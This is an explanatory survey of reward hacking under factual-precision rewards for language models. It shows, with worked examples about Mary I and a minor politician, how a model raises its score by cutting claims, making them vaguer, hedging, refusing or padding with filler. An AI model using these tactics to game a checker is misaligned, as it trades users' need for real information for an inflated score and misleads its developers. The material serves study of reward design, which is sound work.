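# Vague, generic and shortened answers under factual-precision rewards

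## How factual precision is scored and used in training

Large language models write fluent text that often contains false statements, called hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train a model with an automatic fact-checker, which splits each response into short claims, searches for evidence on each, and calculates the share of claims that the evidence supports. This share is the response's factual precision, and developers can use it as a reward, the number that training tries to increase. But a model can also raise its factual precision without knowing anything more, by making fewer or vaguer claims, hedging, declining to answer, or adding true statements that anyone could make. Raising the reward without serving its purpose is called reward hacking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to give much shorter and less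 detailed answers under such a reward.

Suppose someone asks who Mary I of England was, and a model could give any of three answers.

- The detailed answer: "Mary I, daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon, became queen in July 1553 after her supporters deposed Lady Jane Grey. She married Philip of Spain in 1556, and about 280 Protestants burned at the stake in her reign. She died in 1558 at Windsor, and Elizabeth succeeded her."
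- The short answer: "Mary I was a queen of England and a daughter of Henry VIII."
- The general answer: "Mary I was a queen of England. England was then a kingdom, with London as its capital, and its crown normally passed by inheritance. Monarchs ruled with a council, and Parliament met at Westminster. Most people were Christians, lived in the countryside and worked on the land. The Thames runs through London."

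The detailed answer makes ten claims and gets two wrong (the wedding in fact took place in 1554, and Mary died at St James's Palace), so its precision is 8/10, or 80%. The short answer scores 2/2 and the general answer 10/10, both 100%. The detailed answer therefore ranks last on precision, although most people who asked the question would prefer it despite its errors.

### The claim-checking pipeline

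*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later checkers follow. First, a language model breaks the response into claims. Min and colleagues use atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. They chose these over whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 atomic facts each, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Next, a retrieval system fetches passages relevant to each claim, and a second language model judges whether the passages support it. If the response contains T claims and S of them are supported, its factual precision is S/T. A model's overall score is the average over many prompts.

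Automation makes factual-precision scoring usable in training. Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per response, while their automatic estimator came within two percentage points of the human scores for the three systems they tested.

The original FActScore checked biographies against Wikipedia, counting every claim in the text and giving each equal weight. SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, reuses FActScore's extraction prompt but takes its evidence from Google Search. A claim such as "His notable film credits include The Game" can be checked against one actor's Wikipedia page but does not work as a web query because it does not name him. Before searching, SAFE therefore uses a model to rewrite each claim so that it stands on its own. It also discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.

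Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticized both tools in *VERISCORE*. On five texts, SAFE's relevance check discarded 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the discarded claims were relevant. SAFE's extraction also produced fragments such as "3.2 is a number" and split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims. This matters for a reward because a trivial fragment that passes the check adds as much to S as a date that requires factual knowledge.

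VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. It skips advice, opinion and fiction. The extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then checks each claim against up to ten Google Search results. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes the restriction to verifiable claims as the main difference from FActScore and SAFE, which try to check everything. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary measure.

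In all of these tools, a claim marked "unsupported" may still be true. When human annotators checked 320 claims against search results for a study by Song and colleagues, they found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so the verdict depends heavily on where the checker looks. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) checked the same biography claims against web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that answered at length, precision was about twenty points lower with the article. Two of them also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained against such a checker loses reward for some true claims,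 presumably obscure ones most often.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors that come from combining true claims. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a model for a biography of Dick Hanley, the name of both a swimmer and an American football figure. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth and the football figure's year of death. Wikipedia supports each claim, so the paragraph scores 100% even though it doesn't describe a real person.

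FActScore's human annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant to the prompt, and the published percentages are consistent only if such claims count against the score. The automatic estimator drops that label and classifies each claim only as true or false. VeriScore doesn't check relevance either. As an extreme case, Chen and colleagues note that a model would score very well if it recited the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

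### Standing in for recall

Precision is the share of a response's claims that are correct, while recall is the share of the facts it should contain that it does contain. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I that has high precision but leaves out how she was restored to the line of succession and became queen. Measuring recall properly would require a complete list of the relevant facts for every question, which nobody has.

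The common substitute, which came in with SAFE, is to assume that the user wants a certain number of claims, K. Recall is then S/K, with a ceiling of 1, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

with a value of 0 if no claim is supported. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, prefer it to plain precision because a model could otherwise score very high by giving only the one statement it is surest of. The results for SAFE's benchmark that *HalluLens* (2025) reports include a milder case. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models compared, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

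With K set at 10, the three answers about Mary I come out as follows.

| Answer | Claims (T) | Supported (S) | Precision (S/T) | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Short | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0.33 |
| General | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |

F1@K penalises short answers, but general answers still score highest. Scores also depend on the choice of K. GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 but 66.4 at K = 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that the models under comparison produced in each domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. They concede that this favours longer outputs, even on questions where a short answer would do. It also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different pool of models can change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical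 responses.

Chen and colleagues consider K too arbitrary and instead report S, the number of supported claims in a response, which they call the detail level. Detail level differs from length because false claims also take up space. Cutting the two false claims from the detailed answer about Mary would shorten it and raise its precision to 100%, but its detail level would stay at 8. A factuality reward is meant to encourage this kind of change. Length can also grow with little benefit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave more supported claims per response than its non-reasoning counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but its precision was 13 points lower. A drop in word count alone is therefore weak evidence of harm. A drop in S is better evidence, although S includes useless claims as well as useful ones.

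Researchers mostly measure usefulness by win rate. A judge, usually another language model, compares the trained model's response with the starting model's response to the same prompt and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, so 50% means the judge prefers neither model overall. The measure is coarse because a single verdict covers relevance, completeness, style and anything else that influences the judge.

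### From score to training

The simplest way to train on a score is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own highest-scoring responses. Chen and colleagues had a model write ten responses to each prompt and trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision.

Preference tuning also uses the losing responses. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled several responses per prompt, scored each one, and formed every possible pair, marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model. *FLAME* (2024) uses the same method, with ten biographies per name giving 45 pairs, minus ties. A pair records only which response scored higher, so if the more precise biography also tends to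 be shorter, the model can learn brevity as easily as accuracy. To limit this risk, Chen and colleagues trained with DPO only on pairs of responses whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. Huang and Chen instead label individual responses and sentences as good or bad. A response is good if its F1@100 passes a threshold, and a sentence is good if every claim in it is supported. They train on these labels with KTO, a method related to DPO.

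In both kinds of preference tuning, the scored responses normally exist before training starts, though some teams refresh them between rounds. Online reinforcement learning scores fresh responses from the current model at every step. In a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a small group of responses to each prompt (four in Chen and colleagues' work) and the checker scores them all. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If the three answers about Mary formed one group and precision were the reward, the average would be about 0.93. The detailed answer would get an advantage of −0.13 and the other two +0.07 each, so the update would make the model less likely to give detail. The method also needs a fast checker. Chen and colleagues had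 to cut VeriScore's time per response from about two minutes to under five seconds before they could use it this way.

Most of these methods include a brake. The usual objective, as Tian and colleagues give it, is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that response, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the model for responses that have become much likelier than they were at the start, and β sets the price; DPO has the same β inside its loss. The purpose is to stop the model from exploiting quirks of the reward. But the penalty depends only on distance from the starting model. It slows a move towards vagueness and a move towards accuracy alike.

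### Four forms of drift

A model under this kind of reward can drift in four ways, and the scores above register them very unevenly.

A model can write less and make fewer claims, as in the short answer about Mary. This lowers T and usually S, so the detail level and F1@K both reflect the change.

An answer's claims can become less specific, meaning that they rule out less. "Became queen in the 1550s" is safer than "became queen in July 1553", but each counts as one supported claim, so replacing the second with the first doesn't change S, T or F1@K.

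A model can also avoid committing to false claims by hedging or refusing to answer. A hedge weakens a claim or withholds commitment to it, as in saying that Mary "may have" married in 1554 or that details of her marriage "are not available". A refusal makes no claim at all, and its effect on the score depends on how the metric counts it. FActScore averages only over prompts that the model answers. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the biographies in the human evaluation, which Min and colleagues presume improved its precision. Amatya and colleagues instead give zero to a response without claims. For one model whose answers had shrunk to about a word, excluding those empty responses would have raised precision on one test set from 10% to 78%.

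The last form is the filler claim, which is supported but does not help answer the question. The general answer about Mary consists almost entirely of filler claims. Filler raises precision, detail level and F1@K, so a padded answer can score like a knowledgeable one on all three. Only a relevance check on each claim, or a judge who compares whole answers, might catch it.

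## Why a precision-only reward pays for fewer and safer claims

All four forms of drift can raise a precision-only reward, meaning one that depends on factual precision and on nothing that measures quantity, relevance or specificity. Some elementary probability shows why. Let p_i be the probability that the checker will support claim i. For an answer with T claims, expected precision is the mean of these probabilities:

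E[S/T] = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_T) / T

This holds whether or not errors are independent of one another. If the mean is m and the model adds a claim with probability q, expected precision changes by

(q − m) / (T + 1)

An extra claim raises the reward only if it is more likely to pass than the average claim already in the answer, so even a claim that is probably true can lower the reward.

### Cutting and padding

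Suppose a model could make ten claims about a minor politician. Their probabilities of being correct are 0.99 (her nationality), 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 (the name of her primary school).

With all ten claims, expected precision is 0.716. Five claims fall below that mean, and dropping them raises it to 0.932. The claims at 0.90 and 0.85 are now below the mean, and dropping them raises it to 0.97. Repeating this leaves a single claim, with an expected precision of 0.99.

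Some of this cutting is desirable. Suppose a reader gains one unit from each true claim and loses four from each false one. A claim is then worth making if its probability is above 0.8, and the best answer contains the five most probable claims. The threshold would be higher for a reader who minds errors more, but it is fixed for each reader. Under a precision-only reward, the threshold rises with each claim the model cuts, until the model gains by dropping a claim that is 97% likely to be true.

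The model can also raise its reward by padding. If it keeps all ten claims and adds ten filler claims at 0.99 each, expected precision rises from 0.716 to 0.853, although every doubtful claim is still there. Padding takes more text than cutting, since the model would need 38 filler claims to match the precision it gets by cutting five doubtful ones. Padding also raises the probability a real claim needs to be worth keeping. The claim at 0.85 was well above the original mean but is just below the padded one, so dropping it would now raise the reward.

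Amatya and colleagues observed that a published reward based on supported and total claims encouraged padding, because it rose with the number of filler claims in a biography. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a paper on answers written from retrieved documents, uses a "vacuity test" meant to remove such claims by checking each sentence against the question alone.

In online reinforcement learning, an answer that omits a doubtful claim tends to get a positive advantage, so the model can learn to omit such claims without calculating any of these probabilities. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that overly brief or uninformative answers were common in its experiments.

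### Precision and length

The example assumes that a model has a few safe claims and must then rely on weaker ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer answers are less precise, and why. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. Their checker looked for each claim on Wikipedia and, if that failed, ran one Google search. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

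Precision in the biographies fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. These declines are small, so most of the additional text must be correct. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, nearly 90% of the claims in the extra 400 words of biography are supported. Many readers would want those claims, but including them lowers a precision-only reward.

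One possible cause is that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues falsified the opening sentence of each biography, for example by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had GPT-4o continue the text. This lowered the precision of the opening sentence by 14 points, but the remaining text was 91.2% precise, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported too (a correlation of about 0.1), but they found no significant effect beyond that.

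The amount of preceding text didn't matter either. When GPT-4o wrote a 200-word section on a person's career after a section of 100 to 500 words on another topic, precision in the career section stayed within about 0.3 points of 92.5%.

GPT-4o's precision was lower when it had to write more about one topic in a single answer. In one condition, it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, 400 words on the person's career. In the other, it wrote two 400-word answers, each split equally between the two topics. The total text on each topic was the same, but precision was 86.0% in the first condition and 88.3% in the second. Splitting answers between other pairs of topics gave similar gains, of up to 2.9 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably and turns to less certain ones, which they call facts exhaustion.

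The evidence comes from only one model, whose knowledge could not be inspected, so the exhaustion of that knowledge is inferred from its output. A prompt that demands 500 words may also make a model write more than it otherwise would. Still, the pattern matches the derivation in that the next claim is usually less safe than the average of those before it.

### Why vaguer claims are safer

A model can weaken a doubtful claim instead of dropping it. For example, "Mary became queen in July 1553" entails "Mary became queen in 1553", which entails "Mary became queen in the 1550s". A weaker claim is at least as probable as any claim that entails it, and usually more probable.

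Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, control how often a model makes errors by removing its least certain claims. They count an output as correct if the true answer entails it. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is a correct answer when asked where he was born. An empty output is always correct, because it makes no claim and any truth entails it. They tested the method on GPT-4 answers, using labelled examples to set the certainty cut-off for a chosen rate of correctness. On biographies, this raised the share of answers without any error from 30% to 80%, and they report that most claims remained.

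Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe the same relation in terms of possible worlds, the different ways things might be. A specific claim is true in few of these worlds, a vague claim is true in more, and a refusal is compatible with all of them. They see vagueness as a legitimate way to express doubt. For example, a model that usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 can make a claim that covers both years.

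Both methods weaken an answer because the model is uncertain. A precision-only reward favors weakening even when the model is confident. A model with a 97% chance of being right about the month and a 99% chance of being right about the decade gets a higher expected reward for stating only the decade. The gain is larger for doubtful claims. If the model replaces its five least certain claims about the politician with vaguer versions that each have a 0.95 chance of being supported, expected precision rises from 0.716 to 0.941. The answer still has ten claims, so the expected number of supported claims rises from 7.2 to 9.4. Detail level and F1@K therefore also improve, although the answer gives less information.

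The entailment argument applies to whether a claim is true, but may not apply to a checker's verdicts. VeriScore may skip a very vague claim as unverifiable, or search results may not address it directly. Jiang and colleagues add that many automatic metrics reject an answer whose specificity differs from the reference answer's. The claims most likely to pass a checker are presumably general statements that reference works make explicitly.

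### Hedges and refusals

The effect of a hedge depends on how the claim extractor handles it. Suppose a model writes that Mary "may have" married in 1554. If the extractor skips the statement, T falls by one, as if the model had cut the claim. If it strips the hedge and passes on "Mary married in 1554", the hedge doesn't change the score. If it keeps the wording, the checker has to judge the claim that Mary may have married in 1554, which is much harder to reject than the plain statement. Jiang and colleagues note that it is unclear how evaluators should treat such assertions.

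For a refusal, S/T is 0/0, so the developer has to choose a value. If the value is 0, any guess that might be right scores higher on average than a refusal. If it is 1, a refusal scores the same as a perfect answer and, on average, higher than any answer that might contain an error. If the developer leaves refusals out of the average, as FActScore does, the model can raise its average by declining prompts it would answer badly.

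Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing reward that gives "I don't know" a score of 1. Their verifier compares the whole response with retrieved documents and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise, and an admission of ignorance contradicts nothing. They contrast this with the usual all-or-nothing reward for short questions, which gives 0 to wrong answers and refusals alike. A model trained on the usual reward does best by guessing, even when it has a 1% chance of being right. With their reward alone, refusing would score best even when the model has a 99% chance of being right, so they rely on the KL penalty to protect correct answers.

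### The formulas compared

The table below gives the expected rewards for the ten claims about the politician under plain precision, smoothed precision and the all-or-nothing reward. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

| Answer | Plain, S/T | Smoothed, S/(T+1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best claim only | 0.990 | 0.495 | 0.990 |
| Best three | 0.970 | 0.728 | 0.912 |
| Best five | 0.932 | 0.777 | 0.698 |
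| All ten | 0.716 | 0.651 | 0.018 |
| All ten plus ten filler claims | 0.853 | 0.812 | 0.016 |
| All ten, the weakest five made vaguer | 0.941 | 0.855 | 0.540 |
| Refusal | undefined | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues use smoothed precision to avoid dividing by zero. It is plain precision calculated as if every answer had one extra false claim. This lowers the scores of short answers most, and an answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5. Adding a claim raises smoothed precision if its probability of being true exceeds the current score, so without filler the best answer has five claims.

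However, smoothing strengthens the incentive to add filler, because extra claims reduce the weight of the imaginary false one. If the model adds ten filler claims to its best three real ones, smoothed precision reaches 0.915, compared with the 0.777 available without filler. Adding the fourth or fifth real claim to this answer would lower the reward. Smoothing can therefore discourage very short answers but leave less real information in long ones.

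The expected all-or-nothing reward is the probability that every claim passes. If errors are independent, this is the product of the individual probabilities, which is 0.018 for all ten claims. Independence is a reasonable approximation within a single answer, since Zhao and colleagues found that errors depended only weakly on one another. Even if errors were strongly linked, the probability could not exceed 0.30, the probability for the claim least likely to pass. Adding a claim cannot raise the expected reward, because the new claim must also pass.

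Under an all-or-nothing reward, each filler claim with a 99% chance of passing therefore lowers the expected reward by about 1%. Shortening the answer can raise it substantially. Chen and colleagues point out that one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty without a mistake, and even if each of the fifty had a 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only about 61% of the time.

Group comparisons add to the pressure to make fewer claims. If the model writes four ten-claim answers about the politician, there is a 93% chance that all four contain an error. In that case they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the update. If one of the four is instead short and has no errors, while the other three still contain errors, only the short answer gets a positive advantage.

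F1@K has a gentler threshold. As long as S is no larger than K, its formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

and a new claim raises the expected score if its probability exceeds half the current score. With K set at 10, the best answer about the politician includes nine of the ten claims and omits only the one at 0.30. Making claims vaguer raises expected reward under all of these formulas, F1@K included.

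### What the KL penalty can hold back

The calculations so far leave out the KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show what the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty looks like. If training could reach that optimum exactly, the relative odds of two answers A and B would be

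π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

Training multiplies the starting model's odds by a factor that depends on the difference in reward and on β, the weight of the penalty.

The short answer about Mary I has a precision of 100%, and the detailed answer has 80%. Suppose the starting model is a hundred times likelier to give the detailed one. If β is 0.1, the difference of 0.2 in reward multiplies the odds of the short answer by e², or about 7, and the detailed answer remains about 14 times likelier. If β is 0.01, the factor is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and the short answer becomes nearly 5 million times likelier than the detailed one. The two would be equally likely at a β of about 0.043. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value and calculate that, with this β, a difference of just 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³.

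If two answers have equal rewards, the factor is 1 and their relative odds don't change, whatever the value of β. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all error-free answers tie. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that without a penalty, a model that always repeats one correct output scores as well as a model that varies its correct outputs as the starting model did. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the ideal optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the starting model with its incorrect outputs removed and the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Refusals aside, plain precision leads to the same limit, since only error-free answers score 1.

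Even this ideal makes answers on unfamiliar subjects shorter. Suppose the starting model gives a detailed answer 90% of the time and a short one 10% of the time. On the little-known politician, 1.8% of its detailed answers and 91% of its short ones are free of errors. Removing every answer with an error cuts the share of detailed answers from 90% to about 15%. On a famous subject, where the error-free rates might be 90% and 99%, the share falls only to 89%. Ideally, then, answers become much shorter only where the model lacks knowledge, as a careful person's would.

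A real model cannot reach this ideal, because it would have to know the facts well enough to tell which of its detailed answers contain no error. It can only learn which kinds of answer tend to pass. Dymetman argues that when a model cannot represent the filtered distribution, lowering β pushes it towards a few safe outputs. In his example, there are five possible outputs, three of them valid. One model closely matches the filtered model and is valid 93% of the time. Another gives a single output 88% of the time and is valid 98% of the time. At a small enough β, the repetitive model scores better on the objective. Dymetman is writing about reasoning tasks, but a short or generic biography could be a safe output in the same sense.

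In practice, the strength of the penalty matters. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their all-or-nothing reward led to overly short answers at a β of 0.001, and that a β of 0.003 prevented this. The idealised formula cannot explain the difference, since it would eliminate practically every answer with an error at either value. The difference presumably comes from how far a real model drifts during limited training.

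### Accuracy and informativeness in human judgement

Psychologists have described a similar trade-off in how people judge estimates. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), people ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. Their rankings fitted a model in which people weigh an estimate's accuracy against its informativeness.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe a comparison in which participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Although only the wider range contained it, 90% preferred the narrower one. A checker that marks each range as right or wrong would score the narrow range 0 and the wide range 1. Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the distance between the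 truth and the middle of the range by the range's width. The narrow range is less accurate on this measure too (1.4 against 0.06), so its appeal must come from being more informative.

People who give estimates seem to anticipate this preference. When Yaniv and Foster asked for ranges that would contain the truth 95% of the time, the ranges contained it only 43% of the time. They suggest this is partly because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative, but often learns only later whether it was accurate. Under a precision-only reward, the model gets immediate feedback on accuracy and none on informativeness, so we would expect its claims to be too wide instead. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008) found that people with little knowledge often gave answers they weren't confident in, to be informative. When they could say "don't know", some used that option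 to escape the conflict between being informative and being confident.

These findings support rewarding informativeness as well as accuracy, but they do not show how much error to accept in exchange. Yaniv and Foster's participants knew the true number when they chose, so the wrong estimate could not mislead them, whereas someone who asks a model about a drug dose may not know the right answer. Informativeness is also easier to measure for a numerical range, whose width is known, than for a sentence in a biography.

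## 2021 to 2024: early signs in question answering, summarisation and preference tuning

Before anyone trained a model online against a claim checker, researchers had noticed that language models could be more accurate by giving less information. The models in these early studies were far weaker than current ones, so their error rates are mostly of historical interest, but the scoring problems remain.

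### Truthful answers that tell the reader nothing

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, which includes refusals, expressions of doubt and irrelevant truths. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question with "No comment" would be 100% truthful. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty the question raises, and on this measure the same model would score 0%. They loosely compare the two scores to precision and recall.

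The table gives the human judges' verdicts on three models, as percentages of all answers. The "helpful" prompt encouraged the model to be truthful.

| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), default prompt | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-3 (350 million), default prompt | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
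| UnifiedQA (60 million) | 58.0 | 49.2 | 8.0 |

With the "helpful" prompt, the large GPT-3 model gave true answers nearly three times as often. The share of true answers rose by about 38 points, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only 3, so the prompt mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones. This still has some value, because no answer is better than the model's false answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack. But on truthfulness alone, the best GPT-3 result is level with that of UnifiedQA, a tiny question-answering model whose answers were rarely both true and informative. A human participant's answers were both on 87% of questions.

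The smallest GPT-3 model beat the largest on truthfulness, partly because its answers claimed less. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror." The next size up began with a filler claim, that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. The largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. If answers must be informative as well as true, the smallest of the four GPT-3 models drops from first place to last.

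To score informativeness automatically, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 models to predict the human verdicts, but noticed that the models were strongly biased towards labelling longer answers as informative. A developer who used such a model as a second reward might therefore get padded answers instead of refusals.

### Summaries that copy or say less

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it, and the easiest way to write one is to copy from the source. *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a test of faithfulness, reports that factual errors became more frequent as models moved further from the source's wording. A model could therefore appear to have become more faithful only because it copies more.

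In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested whether summarisation methods became more faithful only by copying more of the source. As a control, they plotted the faithfulness that could be expected at each level of copying. Recent methods at the time did not consistently beat this control, but a selector they trained to pick the most faithful and least copied summary of each document did. To show a gain in factual precision, a method likewise has to be more precise than the starting model would be if it simply said less.

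In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, rewarding it for faithfulness to the article. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the article entails the summary, as estimated by an entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another. The classifier scores the summary as a whole, so one unsupported detail can lower the reward for an otherwise accurate sentence, much as it would under an all-or-nothing reward. Roit and colleagues expected that a model might exploit this reward by copying or by giving less information, so they added a KL penalty to prevent it.

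Two versions were trained, one with a weak KL penalty and the other with twice the penalty weight and less random sampling. Three human raters also judged 100 summaries from each model.

| | Before training | Strong penalty | Weak penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
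| Supported, according to the raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Salient, according to the raters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise, according to the raters | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

With the weak penalty, summaries became 18% shorter and shared more of their vocabulary with the article. Verbatim copying increased only slightly, from 0.79 to 0.98 on a measure close to the average length of a copied passage. Roit and colleagues think the increase in shared vocabulary mainly reflects the loss of invented details, which tend to use words not in the article.

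They examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, almost always from unsupported to supported, to see how the summaries had become acceptable to the classifier. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, as when "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" became "arrested". In 13 it had replaced a detail with something broader, such as "returned to Earth" for two astronauts who had "landed in Florida". In 16 it had changed the main claim. These examples come from the version with the strong penalty, whose summaries had barely changed in average length, so a length count would have missed most of this loss of specificity.

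With the strong-penalty version's settings, the summaries from a 220-million-parameter model shrank to about half the length of the reference summaries, while those from the 770-million and 11-billion-parameter models changed little in length. Roit and colleagues call the shortening reward hacking. They suggest that larger models can satisfy the reward and still summarise well, and that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking better when the starting model is larger, because a larger model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability.

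The raters, however, found the large model's shorter summaries more salient and more concise, as well as better supported. This is partly because the model had first learned from reference summaries full of details missing from the articles. The raters judged only 23.6% of those reference summaries to be supported, and the entailment reward removed the model's habit of adding such details. Summaries are also supposed to be short, and anyone who wants more can read the article. Someone who asks a chatbot for a biography has no source article to read, so the same shortening could make the answer worse.

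Results on a second dataset, of Reddit posts, suggest that training shortens summaries less when the starting model makes fewer mistakes. The classifier already accepted 94% of the model's summaries before reinforcement learning and accepted 99% afterwards, while the average length fell by only 4%.

The classifier also missed errors. It accepted 94.7% of the news summaries from the weak-penalty version, while the raters accepted 56.6%. Most of the errors in those summaries were small additions, which training did not discourage when the classifier accepted them. For example, one summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article.

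### Three rewards with different effects on length

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried to reward several qualities at once. Their model answered questions using supplied passages. People marked errors in sample answers, and Wu and colleagues used these marks to train three reward models. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence a positive reward if it detects no irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and a negative one otherwise. The factuality model scores each sentence in the same way, checking for false or unverifiable claims. The completeness model scores the whole answer for missing information.

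They then trained the answering model with all three rewards, and again with each one left out in turn. The relevance and factuality columns below give the share of segments that the corresponding reward model accepted. Completeness scores have no fixed scale, and higher is better.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
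| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. Without the completeness reward, they became 8% shorter, and Wu and colleagues describe them as concise and factual but missing relevant information. This is a mild form of the shortening and omission that a precision-only reward encourages.

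Removing the factuality reward, by contrast, made answers 23% shorter, so that reward had been making them longer. One possible explanation is that the rewards for each sentence were added together, so every further sentence judged correct raised the total, whereas a precision reward averages over claims. The model also had passages to draw on. Without the factuality reward, it ignored them, answered directly and made many mistakes. A factuality reward can therefore lengthen answers if it rewards each correct sentence and the model has material for more of them.

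The relevance reward caused most of the shortening. When Wu and colleagues lowered its weight from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.2, average length rose from 75 to 99 and then to 110, and factuality rose from 0.76 to 0.82 and then to 0.86. They suggest that the relevance reward discourages the model from using background material in the passages, some of which would have prevented errors. During training, the relevance score rose for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose, and they describe the reward models as competing.

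The relevance model agreed with human labels only about 70% of the time. In a sample of 20 disagreements, all concerned supporting information or closely related background. The model could identify direct answers but could not reliably tell useful context from padding, which matters for any attempt to stop filler with a relevance check.

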